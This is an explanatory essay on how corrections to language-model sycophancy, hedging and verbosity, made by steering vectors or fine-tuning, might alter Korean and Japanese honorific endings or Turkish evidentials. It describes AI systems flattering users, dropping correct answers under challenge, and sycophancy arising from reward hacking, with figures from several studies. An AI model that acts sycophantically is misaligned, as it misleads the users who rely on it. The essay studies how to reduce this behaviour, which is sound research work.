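# How one behavioral correction to a language model has different side effects in different languages

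## The corrections, the methods and the grammar of social relations

Large language models, the systems behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, pick up habits in training that users complain about and developers later try to remove, such as flattering the user, qualifying every statement, or writing too much. A correction is a deliberate change meant to reduce such a habit, made by training the model further, adjusting its internal signals while it runs, or giving it a written instruction. The behavior the developer wants to change is the target behavior, and a change in anything else is a side effect. Developers usually build and test a correction in English, but it then applies in every language the model uses.

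Suppose a developer makes an assistant less flattering in this way. The result looks good in English, where the assistant stops praising ordinary questions and tells users when they are wrong. But a user in Seoul who uses the same assistant in Korean finds that it has dropped the polite verb endings a stranger would expect, so it now sounds rude. No English test could have shown this side effect, because English verbs have no polite endings. Another Korean user notices no change, because the correction did not carry over to Korean and the assistant flatters as much as it did before.

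The case is invented. No published experiment appears to have corrected a model's flattery, hedging or response length in several languages and then counted the polite forms, so any answer has to rest on related evidence about how corrections work and how each language's grammar marks the relationship between speaker and listener.

### Three target behaviors

Sycophancy means agreeing with, deferring to or praising users beyond what the facts warrant. *No Matter Who You Are* (Sun, Jun and colleagues, 2026), a study of its origins, defines it in much the same terms. If a user writes that the Berlin Wall fell in 1987 and asks for help with an essay, a sycophantic answer begins "Great topic! 1987 was a turning point for Europe." After a successful correction, the answer begins "You have the date wrong. The Wall fell in 1989."

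That case is easy to score because there is a fact to check against. People also talk to assistants about their quarrels, plans and bad days, and those conversations have no such fact. In *The Social Sycophancy Scale*, Rehani, Oldemburgo de Mello and colleagues (2026) built a questionnaire for them. Across three samples, 877 participants read exchanges between a user and a chatbot and rated the chatbot's conduct. The ratings fell into three groups: uncritical agreement, obsequiousness (excessive flattery, eagerness to please) and excitement. The correlations between the groups were weak to moderate, from 0.27 to 0.62 in the second study, so a chatbot can be obsequious without agreeing with everything. A correction could presumably lower one without changing the others.

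Hedging is wording that marks a claim as less than certain. Correction changes "Water may generally tend to boil at around 100 °C at sea level, though you may wish to verify this" to "Water boils at 100 °C at sea level." Many hedges reflect real uncertainty, and a developer who removes those makes the model worse. Hedging also overlaps with sycophancy. Rehani and colleagues describe earlier work that counted hedging in place of clear guidance as a way of protecting the user's self-image. They included hedging in their first list of nine facets of sycophancy, but it did not emerge as a separate group in the final scale.

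A verbose answer is longer than the request needs. Asked for the capital of Australia, a verbose model might answer "That's a great question! Many people assume that it is Sydney, which is the country's largest city, but the capital of Australia is in fact Canberra." The corrected answer is "Canberra." The long answer also flatters the user. The three habits often appear in the same sentence, so a developer who cuts one sometimes cuts another by accident.

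### Steering

As a model reads and writes, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers for every token (a word or a piece of one). These lists are the model's activations; in Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, each holds 4,096 numbers. Steering means changing them while the model runs. Raj (2026), in *How Far Can You Steer?*, works with a standard recipe, contrastive activation addition. It starts from prompts that each come with two opposed answers, one showing the behavior and one showing its opposite. For sycophancy Raj used 900 of these pairs. The experimenter runs the model on both answers, records the activation at the answer's position in one chosen layer, subtracts the second from the first and averages over all pairs:

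v = (1/N) · Σᵢ (hᵢ⁺ − hᵢ⁻)

Here N is the number of pairs, hᵢ⁺ is the activation for the answer in pair i that shows the behavior, and hᵢ⁻ is the activation for its opposite. The result v is the steering vector. To use it, the developer adds it to the activations while the model writes:

h′ = h + αv

In this formula, h is the model's original activation at that layer, h′ is the activation that replaces it, and α sets the strength and sign of the change. With a sycophancy vector, a positive α makes the model more sycophantic, a negative α makes it less so, and zero leaves it unchanged.

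In a toy model, each activation has two numbers. If the sycophantic answers average (3, 1) and the candid ones average (1, 2), then v is (2, −1). Steering an activation of (2, 2) with α = −0.5 gives (2, 2) − (1, −0.5) = (1, 2.5), which is closer to the candid average.

The right layer cannot be known in advance, so Raj first tests every layer at α = −1 and +1, then tests nine strengths from −2 to 2 in the nine layers around the best one. Activations are larger in some layers and models than in others, so the same α can be a relatively stronger or weaker change. Raj therefore also reports the length of the added vector divided by the typical length of an activation at that layer. In *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026) build a similar scaling into the formula itself. They also find that steering one behavior commonly changes many others.

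Steering lowered sycophancy in all 30 configurations tested in *Token-Level Diagnosis of Sycophancy in LLMs with Attribution-Guided Steering* (2026). In one, the rate for Qwen3-8B, a small model from Alibaba, fell from 57.0% to 25.3%.

Such a vector can capture more than sycophancy. The subtraction cancels whatever the two answers share and keeps whatever differs between them on average. If the sycophantic answers are also warmer or longer than the candid ones, warmth and length go into v as well. *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy* (2026) reports a test of whether a model would agree with each of two opposite stances. Steering against sycophancy cut agreement with one class of opinions by 92% for one stance and by 75% for the opposite one, which is what a developer might hope for. But it also cut agreement with correct statements of hard fact by 20%, making the model less willing to affirm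 that the Earth is round. The vector had captured agreement in general, not just the unwarranted agreement that counts as sycophancy.

A developer also cannot tell from English pairs how a vector built from them will affect polite verb endings, because the pairs contain none.

### Fine-tuning

Fine-tuning is further training that changes the model's weights, the billions of stored numbers it uses to compute its activations. After fine-tuning, there is no α to lower, so a developer who wants a weaker correction has to go back to an earlier copy of the model or train again.

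In supervised fine-tuning, the developer collects prompts and pairs each with the answer the model should give. For example, the essay request with the wrong year, 1987, is paired with a reply that gives the correct one, 1989. Training adjusts the weights to make each token of that reply more probable, given the prompt and the tokens before it. It does this by lowering −Σₜ log p(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁), where x is the prompt, yₜ is the token at position t of the wanted answer, and p is the probability the model assigns to it. With enough varied examples, the model begins to answer new prompts in the same manner. The formula covers every token of the answer, including those that reflect traits the developer did not care about, so if the example answers are curt as well as candid, the model trains on the curtness too.

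Preference training starts from comparisons in which people, or another model acting as judge, see two answers to one prompt and pick the better one. In the classic version, a second model, the reward model, learns to assign each answer a score r such that the probability of answer A beating answer B is 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))). Developers then train the assistant to produce answers with high scores. To correct sycophancy this way, they supply comparisons in which the candid answer wins. The same procedure is also a leading suspected cause of sycophancy, because if raters like hearing that they are right, training rewards agreement. Sun and colleagues cite earlier work that attributes sycophancy to biased preference data and reward hacking, in which a model exploits flaws in its reward.

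They tested Google's Gemma-2-9B before and after post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant. On open-ended personal questions, the score for validating the user's feelings rose from 0.04 to 0.58, and the score for indirectness rose from 0.32 to 0.71. The score for accepting the user's framing of the problem barely changed, from 0.26 to 0.28. Post-training combines supervised and preference training, so the comparison cannot show which of them caused the increases.

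Unless the developer restricts them by language, steering and fine-tuning apply to every language. Steering adds the same vector to the activations whether the user writes in English or Korean, and the model uses the same fine-tuned weights for both.

### How grammar carries social information

Register is the level of formality and social distance that wording conveys. English speakers can mark it with vocabulary and titles ("Sir", "Dr. Lee") or leave it unmarked. As Mukherjee, Mehta and colleagues (2025) point out in *Women, Infamous, and Exotic Beings*, English has no grammatical honorifics, which are pronoun or verb forms that mark respect. Hindi has them, so a Hindi speaker saying "She is a doctor" must choose between *ve chikitsak hain*, which shows respect for her, and *vaha chikitsak hai*, which does not. The norms for choosing vary even between related languages. In a sample of 10,000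 Wikipedia articles in each language, each about one person, honorific forms appeared in 86.6% of the Bengali articles and 77.9% of the Hindi ones.

German and French mark the choice with the word for "you". Germans say *du* to friends, relatives and children and *Sie* to adults they do not know well. The French choose between *tu* and *vous* in roughly the same way, but have their own customs about when to switch. The verb changes with the pronoun.

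Korean has a much larger system. Yoon, Yoo and colleagues (2022), in *Building Korean Linguistic Resource for NLU Data Generation*, distinguish markers of respect for the subject of the sentence, for its object and for the hearer. All three appear in a single example from Kim Mu-rim (2008), in *‘자시다, 잡수다, 잡숫다, 잡수시다’의 어원*, an article on the history of Korean verbs for eating. A son tells his mother that his grandmother is serving his grandfather a meal:

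할머니께서 할아버지께 진지를 드리십니다 (*halmeonikkeseo harabeojikke jinjireul deurisimnida*)

The particle *-kkeseo* and the *-si-* inside the verb show respect for the grandmother, who is the subject. The particle *-kke*, a respectful noun for "meal" and a respectful verb for "give" show respect for the grandfather. The ending *-mnida* shows respect for the mother, who is listening but isn't mentioned in the sentence. If the son were telling a younger sibling instead, he would end the verb as *deurisinda*, which keeps the *-si-* for the grandmother.

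The endings that depend on the listener are called speech levels, and a speaker who finishes a sentence with a verb has to choose one. Yoon and colleagues list six levels and note that two are fading. Three matter most for an assistant. Companies use the formal polite level (*hapsyo-che*) with customers. The everyday polite level (*haeyo-che*) suits most strangers and colleagues. The intimate level (*hae-che*) is for talking to close friends or children, and it is rude from a stranger.

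The subject marker *-si-* works differently. *Proximity and Same Case Marking Do Not Increase Attraction Effect in Comprehension* (Kwon and Sturt, 2019), an eye-tracking study of Korean readers, explains that the marker can be used only with a subject who merits respect (a teacher, but not a burglar) and that a speaker may omit it without making the sentence unacceptable. A model could therefore stop using *-si-* and still write correct Korean. A check for grammatical errors would miss the change, though a user might well notice it.

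Japanese has a similar division. The verb ending *-masu* shows politeness to the listener, while separate honorific verbs show respect for the people the sentence is about. *An EEG Analysis of Honorification in Japanese* distinguishes subject-honorific verbs, which show respect for whoever does the action, from object-honorific verbs, which show respect for the person on the receiving end. That person must also rank above the subject.

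Turkish speakers must mark how they know about a past event when they talk about it, according to *Does evidentiality support source monitoring and false belief understanding?*, a study of Turkish- and English-speaking children. This kind of grammatical marker is called an evidential. *Geldi* means "came" and indicates that the speaker saw it happen, while *gelmiş* means "came" and indicates that the speaker heard about it or worked it out. *Looking at the evidence in visual world* gives the same contrast for "ate", with *yedi* and *yemiş*. Linguists do not fully agree that these suffixes are primarily evidentials. *Language and "Theory of Mind" development of bilingual and monolingual children* reports that some accounts treat *-miş* as mainly a marker of completed action.

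An English writer who removes a hedge such as "apparently" sounds surer without making a new claim about where the information came from. On the evidential reading, a Turkish writer who replaces *gelmiş* with *geldi* also sounds surer, but now claims to have been there. In conversation, Korean sentence endings often convey how certain the speaker is, or whether the speaker inferred the information or only heard it, according to *Development of Clause Chaining in Korean*. The end of a Korean sentence can also express respect, so a correction aimed at either respect or certainty changes the part of the sentence that can express both.

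### "You have the date wrong" in four languages

The corrected answer to the user with the Berlin Wall essay began by plainly contradicting them. Anyone translating that opening would have to decide what kind of relationship the model and the user have.

| Language | Sentence | Relationship conveyed |
|---|---|---|
| English | You have the date wrong. | Unmarked |
| German | Du irrst dich im Datum. | Familiar |
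| German | Sie irren sich im Datum. | Polite |
| Korean | 날짜를 틀렸어. (*naljjareul teullyeosseo*) | Intimate; rude to a stranger |
| Korean | 날짜를 틀렸어요. (*naljjareul teullyeosseoyo*) | Polite, everyday |
| Korean | 날짜를 틀리셨습니다. (*naljjareul teullisyeotseumnida*) | Formal, with added respect for the user |
| Japanese | 日付を間違えている。 (*hizuke o machigaete iru*) | Plain |
| Japanese | 日付を間違えています。 (*hizuke o machigaete imasu*) | Polite |
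| Japanese | 日付を間違えていらっしゃいます。 (*hizuke o machigaete irasshaimasu*) | Polite, with added respect for the user |

The same English sentence can be used with a child, a customer or a judge, though tone of voice and context may make it kind or harsh. In German, the pronoun, the verb and the reflexive all change with the form of address. A German writer can avoid choosing a form by leaving out "you", as in *Das Datum stimmt nicht* ("The date isn't right").

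Rewording of that sort does not help in Korean, because the Korean sentences in the table already contain no word for "you". The speaker makes the choice in the verb. According to the Korean lessons of the University of British Columbia (UBC), such a verb consists of the base, then *-si-* if the speaker wants it, then the past marker, then an ending, without which the verb is incomplete. The base 틀리- ("be wrong", "get wrong") becomes 틀렸- in the past, and the speaker adds *-eo* for the intimate level or *-eoyo* for the polite one. With *-si-*, the past base is 틀리셨-, and the formal ending *-seumnida* completes it. Speakers mark respect for the listener (in the ending) separately from respect for the subject (with *-si-*), even when the user is both, so 틀렸습니다, which is formal but lacks *-si-*, is also good Korean.

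The Korean verb ending *-da*, which looks neutral in books and reports, belongs to a low speech level when addressed to a person in conversation, so using it is also a choice about how to mark the relationship. A Korean writer can avoid marking the relationship only by dropping the verb and writing something like "date error".

Dropping *-si-* here makes the sentence slightly less respectful and also makes it unclear who was wrong. According to the UBC lessons, speakers must not use *-si-* about themselves, so 틀리셨습니다 can hardly mean "I got it wrong". 틀렸습니다 can mean that, and an assistant that has just been challenged about a date might well use it to apologize.

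### Politeness is separate from sycophancy

날짜를 틀리셨습니다 has the formal ending and the respectful *-si-*, but it flatly tells the user that they got the date wrong. An answer can also be over-familiar and sycophantic, as when an assistant responds to the 1987 claim with 맞아 (*maja*, "that's right", at the intimate level). A developer may want the first answer and not the second, which would mean asking the model to change what it asserts while keeping its verb endings.

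Jeong, Park and colleagues (2026) test Korean-speaking car assistants in *LoCar*. They score whether a reply keeps to an assigned speech level separately from whether it handles the driver's request well, and they describe such social signals as independent of factual correctness.

Human raters may not reliably distinguish obsequiousness from politeness. Two of the three obsequiousness items on the scale from Rehani and colleagues ask whether the chatbot seemed eager to please and whether it tried to get into the user's good graces. Someone rating Korean or Japanese text could easily count humble and honorific forms as evidence of both, and a correction trained on such ratings would then discourage ordinary good manners. This is an inference from the wording of the items, and Rehani and colleagues did not test it.

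A second possible link is the presence of a listener. Sun and colleagues trained a raw model on conversations in which the label "John" replaced the usual "user", and found it about equally sycophantic toward names that had not appeared in training. They conclude that having someone to address brings out the behavior, whoever that is. They studied three signals of an addressee: the chat format, the conversational setting and first-person pronouns. They did not study verb endings, which mark speech level in Korean and so signal an addressee in sentence after sentence.

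Models also use Korean endings inconsistently before any correction. Jeong and colleagues found that current models often fail to keep to the speech level they have been told to use. If an assistant slips from 틀렸어요 to 틀렸어, the cause may therefore be a correction or an inconsistency the model already had.

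## Why the same correction could act differently in each language

Comparing an assistant's Korean before and after a correction can reveal a side effect, such as more intimate endings than its existing inconsistency would explain, but not the cause. Developers need to know the cause to decide which other languages to check. If a correction does the same thing in every language, they can learn most of what they need from English. If it does the most harm where training text is scarce, languages like Hausa are the main concern. If grammar is responsible, Korean and Japanese need special attention even though models write them well. There is some evidence for each possibility, most of it from studies of something other than sycophancy, and more than one could be true at once.

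### One representation for all languages

Anthropic asked its model Claude for the opposite of "small" in several languages. In each language, the same internal features (patterns of activation that correspond to a concept) became active for smallness and oppositeness. These led to a concept of largeness, which the model then expressed in the language of the question. Larger models shared more of these features across languages.

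*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) repeats the exercise on Llama 3.1 8B with 54 prompts in nine languages. Neurons that track the concept are in the early and middle layers, while those that track the language occur throughout, with a large peak in the final layers. *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders* (2025) reports shared circuits even in models trained without a dominant language, so the sharing is apparently not just a result of English dominating the training data.

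If the model represents agreeing with the user in a way that is shared across languages, as it does largeness, a correction lowers agreement in all of them, along with anything else the steering vector happens to contain. The side effects in Korean should then be what you would get by translating the corrected English answers. If English answers lose a third of their softening phrases, Korean answers should too. Korean verb endings should hardly change, because a good translator would hardly change them when the English got blunter.

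Antonyms are an easy case, though. *When Meanings Meet* (2026), a study of how shared concept spaces form during training, cautions that these spaces may behave differently in open-ended writing, which is most of what an assistant does. *Where Are Language-Specific Features Represented in Multilingual LLMs?* (2026) disputes that the middle layers are neutral between languages. Martins and Dunn ran 400,000 sentences from the European Parliament, each in Portuguese, Spanish and French, through Llama 3.2 1B. In the first, middle and last layers, at least 98% of sentences were closer to the average for their own language than to either of the other averages.

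That finding doesn't rule out a correction that acts the same way in every language, even if the language can be identified from the activations in every layer. Suppose an activation is roughly a meaning plus a constant for the language, h = m + ℓ. Both answers in a contrast pair are in the same language, so the subtraction that produces the steering vector cancels ℓ.

The results in *Double Trouble* (2026) are harder to reconcile with full sharing. In 40 small models, learning a second language shifted the meanings of English concepts by more than English-only models differed from one another. Different second languages could shift the same concept toward opposite ends of a scale. In *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (2026), circuits for one grammatical task shared mechanisms across four European languages but also carried signals specific to each language.

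### The amount of training text

A low-resource language has little text available for training. A model learns such a language less well, so a correction that has a modest effect in English may have a very large effect there.

In *Steering with Multilingual Lexicons for Sentiment Control in Low-Resource Languages*, Laurent, Al Kautsar and colleagues (2026) tested this with sentiment rather than sycophancy. They made steering vectors from lists of positive and negative words and applied them to three small models in 11 languages. A trial counted as a success if the text had the intended sentiment and stayed in the right language. With a vector made from English words, Google's Gemma-3 succeeded 95.0% of the time in English, 80.2% in Japanese, 54.6% in Hausa and 25.6% in Sundanese.

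At higher strengths some outputs became incoherent, which Laurent and colleagues call linguistic collapse. They attribute this to the size of the correction relative to the activation it changes. In Gemma-3 a typical Javanese activation had a length of about 2,000, while a vector made from all 11 languages had a length of about 5,000, two and a half times as long. Yoo, Rozen and Harris (2026), in *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space*, also found that a model's internal directions differ more from the English ones in languages with less text on the web.

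If this explanation is right, the correction should disrupt languages with less training text more, regardless of their grammar. The side effects should also look like damage, such as garbled sentences, odd word choices or switches into another language. Japanese, which has a lot of training text, should be affected little. Fluent Korean that has only become rude would not fit this explanation well.

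The amount of text in a language cannot fully explain the differences, even for sentiment. With the English vector, Japanese did worse than Indonesian in all three models (23.9% against 42.9% in Qwen3, for instance), although Laurent and colleagues class Japanese as high-resource and Indonesian as mid-resource. The script, the grammar or the way the model splits words into tokens might be responsible.

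*Behavioral Reprogramming of Open-Weights Models* (2026) describes a case closer to sycophancy and verbosity, in which a model was fine-tuned to be direct and brief, then tested in seven European languages with ten scenarios in each. The paper attributes a collapse of the new behavior to words splitting into too many tokens and to a lack of multilingual preference training. But six of the seven languages have familiar and polite words for "you", and the seventh is English, so the test could hardly distinguish a tokenizer problem from a grammatical one.

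### Grammar that forces a choice

Full Korean sentences have to mark the speaker's relationship with the listener, which English sentences can leave out. The marker is one of the suffixes on the final verb, which can have up to seven, according to *Foundations and Evaluations in NLP* (2025).

A model writing in Korean has to choose a speech level. It can base that choice on the developer's instructions, the user's own style and the sentences it has already written. It may also use an internal estimate of how it stands in relation to the user. Every full Korean sentence has to express that relationship, but English sentences don't, so a correction that changes the estimate might affect Korean answers without showing in English ones.

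The most obvious thing that sycophancy and polite endings might share is deference. They might also share the recognition of a listener. Sun and colleagues found internal features for this recognition in two instruction-tuned models and steered them up and down. In Gemma-2-9B, steering moved sycophancy significantly in the intended direction in 58 of 60 comparisons. On posts about personal conflicts, the score for validating the user's feelings rose from 0.50 to 0.81 when they strengthened the sense of being in a conversation, and fell to 0.41 when they weakened it. Steering random features had no such effect.

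If either candidate affects Korean verb endings, the two should change them in different ways. A model that became less deferential might switch from the polite 틀렸어요 to the intimate 틀렸어, while one that stopped writing as if to a listener might shift toward 틀렸다, the plain form found in books.

The evidence that a model's internal machinery follows grammar is better for a related case, subject-verb agreement. *Shared Circuits for Shared Grammar* (Gidi, Almudévar and colleagues, 2026) studied 29 languages: 24 that change the verb to match its subject, four that do not in the forms tested, and English, which does so only in the third person singular ("she walks"). The study located the attention heads (components that move information between words) that produce the right verb form. These heads were similar across the languages that change their verbs. The heads for English resembled them more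 closely in the third person singular, where English adds an ending.

If honorifics work the same way, which is untested, Korean and Japanese may share machinery that English barely uses. A vector from English pairs might not affect that machinery, which could protect the two languages from side effects. The grammar explanation holds only if the choice of ending depends on something that English pairs do capture.

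If it does, Korean and Japanese should show extra changes in register, in sentences that are otherwise fluent and correct. *From Weights to Activations* (Ostermann, Gurgurov and colleagues, 2026) uses "specificity" to mean how well a method changes its target without affecting unrelated behavior, and it rates steering well on this measure. But a correction could be specific in English and still change register in Korean.

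This explanation works even if the model uses the same representations for every language. The middle layers could hold one shared quantity for deference, which the final layers turn into optional phrases in English and compulsory endings in Korean. Shared representations would therefore lead to the same side effects only if the final layers also turned the same internal change into equivalent wording in each language.

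### An invented example with a threshold

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose one direction in a model's activations tracks agreement with the user, and another, at right angles to it, tracks deference. A developer makes a sycophancy vector v from English pairs in which the flattering answers are also fairly deferential. The vector has a component of 0.9 along agreement and 0.44 along deference.

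The correction subtracts αv with α = 4. Agreement falls by 4 × 0.9 = 3.6, as the developer intended. Deference also falls by 4 × 0.44 = 1.76, from 2.0 to 0.24.

Suppose the number of softening phrases in a batch of English answers is proportional to the model's deference. Suppose also that another language has a polite verb ending, which the model uses whenever its deference is above 0.5.

| α | Deference | Softening phrases in English | Verb ending in the other language |
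|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.00 | 20 | Polite |
| 2 | 1.12 | 11 | Polite |
| 3 | 0.68 | 7 | Polite |
| 3.5 | 0.46 | 5 | Intimate |
| 4 | 0.24 | 2 | Intimate |

As the correction's strength, α, increases, English loses its softeners gradually, but the other language's endings don't change until α reaches about 3.4, or (2.0 − 0.5) / 0.44. Past that threshold, the ending of every sentence changes. A developer who checked the endings at a strength of 3 and released the correction at 4 would have had no warning of this change.

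In a real model, the step would be less sharp, because the model picks endings by probability and from several cues. It also continues from its own text, so one intimate ending early in an answer could make the next more likely.

We do not yet know whether real sycophancy vectors contain deference. Jain, Yost and Abdullah (2025), in *Sycophancy as compositions of Atomic Psychometric Traits*, compared sycophancy vectors with vectors for six personality traits in models of up to 3 billion parameters. In their preliminary results, sycophancy overlapped most with extraversion and hardly at all with conscientiousness, openness or emotionality. None of the six traits is deference itself, so the results support the idea that a sycophancy vector mixes several traits, but not the particular mixture in the example.

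Jain, Yost and Abdullah later prompted Gemma-2 to be sycophantic out of warmth, out of a wish for approval, or to avoid conflict (*Gotta Catch them all*, 2026). They describe the conflict-avoiding answers as hedged and cautiously deferential. The three kinds of sycophancy shared one strong direction and differed only along weaker ones. If deference is part of what they share, almost any sycophancy correction puts polite endings at risk. If it belongs mainly to the conflict-avoiding kind, a correction based only on examples of gushing praise might not affect them.

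### Different starting points and courteous examples

The same correction could have different effects in two languages with identical grammar because the model starts from a different point in each. In the invented example, a language that starts with deference at 2.5 ends at 0.74 and keeps its polite endings, while one that starts at 2.0 loses them all. Starting points could differ because the training text differed between the languages. The constant ℓ could also contribute because, although it drops out of the steering vector, it remains in the activation that the vector changes.

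Even if a behavior were equally common in two languages at the start, the same correction could affect them differently. In *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy*, the model initially agreed with opinions of the sycophantic kind 93% of the time and with correct statements of hard fact 96% of the time. The same steering cut the first rate by 89% and the second by only 14%.

The English examples can also cause problems, because human raters may mistake politeness for obsequiousness. Automatic scores have a similar weakness. In *Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy*, Isley, Gaebler and colleagues (2026) took comments from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly, choosing cases in which the top comment said yes. A language model rewrote each comment to engage more considerately with the person's view. The rewrites kept the original verdict in 97.9% of cases, yet they scored markedly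 higher on standard measures of social sycophancy.

A correction built on those scores would push the model away from courtesy as well as agreement. English answers might become curt, and in Korean the endings could also change if the grammar explanation is right. People wanted to keep the courtesy. In an experiment with 200 participants, Isley and colleagues found that the considerate versions of human comments rated 1.5 points higher on a seven-point scale.

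Even if a model represents courtesy and agreement separately, a correction to one may still affect the other. *Dual-Stance Evaluation* reports that sycophantic and factual agreement occupied distinct regions of the activation space, but that the steering direction overlapped equally with both. Better examples might help separate them. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (2025) argues that agreement and praise are separate behaviors, which suggests that a developer could target one of them. Isley and colleagues made models more considerate without making them more deferential by first anchoring the models to their own independent judgment. They did that work in English, where considerate wording doesn't require a particular verb ending.

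### Hedging

Assistants probably hedge more than they need to in English. Zhao and Hawkins (2025), in *Comparing human and LLM politeness strategies in free production*, found that models rely too heavily on hedging and indirectness even where people would build rapport instead, for example with a compliment. Hedges both limit a claim and soften its delivery, so a correction aimed at the first function can easily affect the second.

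In Turkish, replacing *gelmiş* with *geldi* removes a hedge and changes the claim about the source. Turkish newspapers routinely use the *geldi* form for events the reporter did not see, so the harm depends on the setting. The change gives a user who asks about a rumor a false impression of the evidence, but a reader of a history summary probably won't notice it.

In Korean, 왔대요 (*watdaeyo*) means "I hear they came" at the everyday polite level. A correction that removed only an unnecessary hedge would give 왔어요 (*wasseoyo*), which drops the hearsay but stays polite. If the vector also contained deference, the result could be 왔어 (*wasseo*), which drops both the hearsay and the politeness.

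The grammar explanation therefore predicts that the same hedging correction will have different side effects in different languages. Claims about sources should change in Turkish, and in Korean speech levels may change too. If the cause is instead low resources, the correction should remove hedges erratically or leave them in place, and it should not particularly affect evidentials.

### Length

Polite forms often have more syllables. "You got it wrong" is three syllables in intimate Korean (틀렸어), four at the everyday polite level (틀렸어요) and six in the formal, respectful version (틀리셨습니다). Japanese sentences also get longer as they get more respectful. German does not follow this pattern, since the informal *du irrst dich* and the formal *Sie irren sich* both have three words.

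If a developer rewards short answers during training and counts length in every language, the reward slightly favors the shorter, ruder Korean ending in every sentence. Cutting a whole opening paragraph shortens an answer far more, so the pressure on endings may be too weak to matter until the answers are already short. In German, switching to *du* barely shortens an answer.

Steering would work differently because a vector made from long and short English answers contains no information about Korean syllables. It could affect Korean endings only if the long answers were also more deferential, and courtesy in English doesn't necessarily take more words. In the survey by Isley and colleagues, the considerate versions of human originals were only 6.5 words longer on average, and the considerate versions of model answers were not longer than the originals.

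### Which languages to compare

The most useful comparison is between Korean and Japanese, which make speakers choose a respect level, and low-resource languages that do not, such as Hausa and Swahili. Yoo and colleagues class Japanese as high-resource, Korean as medium and Swahili as low, based on the amount of web text in each language. English and Javanese cover the other two combinations, since English is high-resource and does not require a choice of respect level, while Javanese is low-resource and does.

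| | No obligatory respect level | Obligatory respect level |
|---|---|---|
| More training text | English | Japanese, Korean |
| Little training text | Hausa, Swahili | Javanese |

If shared representations determine the side effects, all four groups should change alike. If resource level determines them, the bottom row should have worse side effects than the top, with Swahili affected more than Korean. If grammar determines them, the right-hand column should show more change in register than the left, even in Japanese, for which the model has plenty of text. Testing Javanese alone could not separate the effects of resource level and grammar, because Javanese has little text and also has speech levels. Laurent and colleagues had to specify one of those levels when they translated their test prompts.

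Counting polite endings shouldn't be the only measure, because Swahili has no such endings to lose and the count would be biased toward the grammar explanation. It would be fairer for researchers to ask native speakers of each language how distant or rude the answers sound before and after the correction, and to record errors and switches of language separately. If the answers became less polite without containing more errors in Korean and Japanese, but not in Swahili or English, the difference would be hard to explain by anything except grammar.

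## Agreement, hedging and length in unmodified models across languages

A correction changes a model's existing behavior, which already differs between languages. Pokharel and Agrawal (2026), in *Disentangling Robustness and Sycophancy in Multilingual LLMs*, asked three models factual questions in six languages and then challenged their answers. On one set of questions, the small model Qwen 2.5 7B gave up 64% of its correct answers in English but only 10% in Japanese.

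Suppose a developer applies a correction of the same strength to this model in both languages, and it lowers the log-odds of each rate p, ln(p / (1 − p)), by 1.5 (an invented figure). The English rate falls from 64% to 29% and the Japanese rate from 10% to under 3%, so the assistant is still fairly sycophantic in English. To get the English rate down to 10%, the developer would have to lower the log-odds by about 2.8, which would put the Japanese rate below 1%.

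A rate that low isn't necessarily good, because users who challenge an answer are sometimes right. When the models in these tests started with a wrong answer and changed it under challenge, they switched to the right one 40–45% of the time. A model that almost never changes its answer would also keep wrong answers it could have fixed. Japanese users would also get the full side effects of the larger dose of the correction, such as any loss of deference, although there was little sycophancy in Japanese to remove.

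The example assumes that one dose is equally strong in both languages, but the strength of a steering dose often differs between languages, as Laurent and colleagues found for sentiment. Either way, a developer who wants to match doses across languages has to know how the unmodified model behaves in each one.

### Scarce training text and agreement

The largest study of how much unmodified models agree with users suggests that they agree more in languages with little training text. In *Sycophancy as a Multilingual Alignment Failure*, Shah, Singh and colleagues (2026) tested six small models in 38 languages. In each language they used 150 prompts on each of 33 topics, from entertainment to illegal activities, for a total of 1,128,600 tests. In one prompt, a user who has started eating only meat asks whether plants are mostly toxic.

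The models wrote no answers. Shah and colleagues gave each model two ready-made replies, one that agreed with the user and one that didn't, and computed how probable the model found each:

S = (1/N) · Σᵢ log P(tᵢ | x, t₁ … tᵢ₋₁)

Here x is the prompt, tᵢ is token i of the reply and N is the number of tokens in the reply. Dividing by N keeps a long reply from scoring lower just because it is long. A test counted as sycophantic if the agreeing reply had the higher S.

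| Model | High-resource (19 languages) | Low-resource (14) | Nearly absent from instruction training (5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 24.1% | 31.5% | 35.2% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 26.3% | 42.5% | 45.2% |
| Aya Expanse 8B | 37.3% | 46.6% | 55.3% |
| Mistral 7B | 28.0% | 52.8% | 57.2% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 26.0% | 26.9% | 39.2% |
| Sarvam-M | 20.5% | 19.5% | 56.8% |

The languages in the last column are Assamese, Burmese, Khmer, Lao and Odia. Every model agreed more in these languages than in the high-resource ones, and the increase was about as large for dangerous topics as for harmless ones (20 and 18 points, respectively, for Qwen).

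Shah and colleagues attribute much of this to tokenization. Most tokenizers give more of their vocabulary to high-resource languages, so they split Lao or Khmer words into many fragments. They argue that the model represents the meaning of these fragmented words poorly, which makes its training to disagree less effective. In general-purpose models such as Mistral and Qwen, sycophancy rose with the average number of tokens per word.

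Gemma 3 and Sarvam-M, a model built for Indian languages, also fit the account. Their tokenizers handle Indian scripts efficiently, and both models agreed about as often in the low-resource languages, most of which are South Asian, as in the high-resource ones. But both had also been trained more on those languages. Shah and colleagues call their evidence causal, but separating the effect of the tokenizer from that of the training would take an experiment that changed the tokenizer and kept the training text the same.

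Part of the increase may not be sycophancy. A model that understood neither reply, and had no other reason to prefer one, would pick the agreeing reply half the time. The rates in the last column run from 35% to 57%, so a model close to guessing would produce similar numbers. Guessing doesn't explain why several models picked the agreeing reply more than 70% of the time on dangerous topics in languages such as Khmer and Lao. That could be real agreement, but it could also be an effect of repetition. In the published examples, the agreeing replies repeat more of the user's phrases, and repeated phrases are easy to predict even in a language the model barely knows.

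The models date from 2024 and the first half of 2025, and the largest has 24 billion parameters, so their rates are a poor guide to how the assistants most people use now behave. Small open models like these do still run on phones and laptops.

### Not knowing and giving in

A model that agrees with a false claim in one language may not know the correct answer in that language. To distinguish this from sycophancy, Pokharel and Agrawal asked every question twice. They used the same 100 questions about common misconceptions and 100 exam questions in each language. After the first answer, they contradicted the model, told it that most people disagreed, expressed doubt, or said it would mean a lot to them if it reconsidered.

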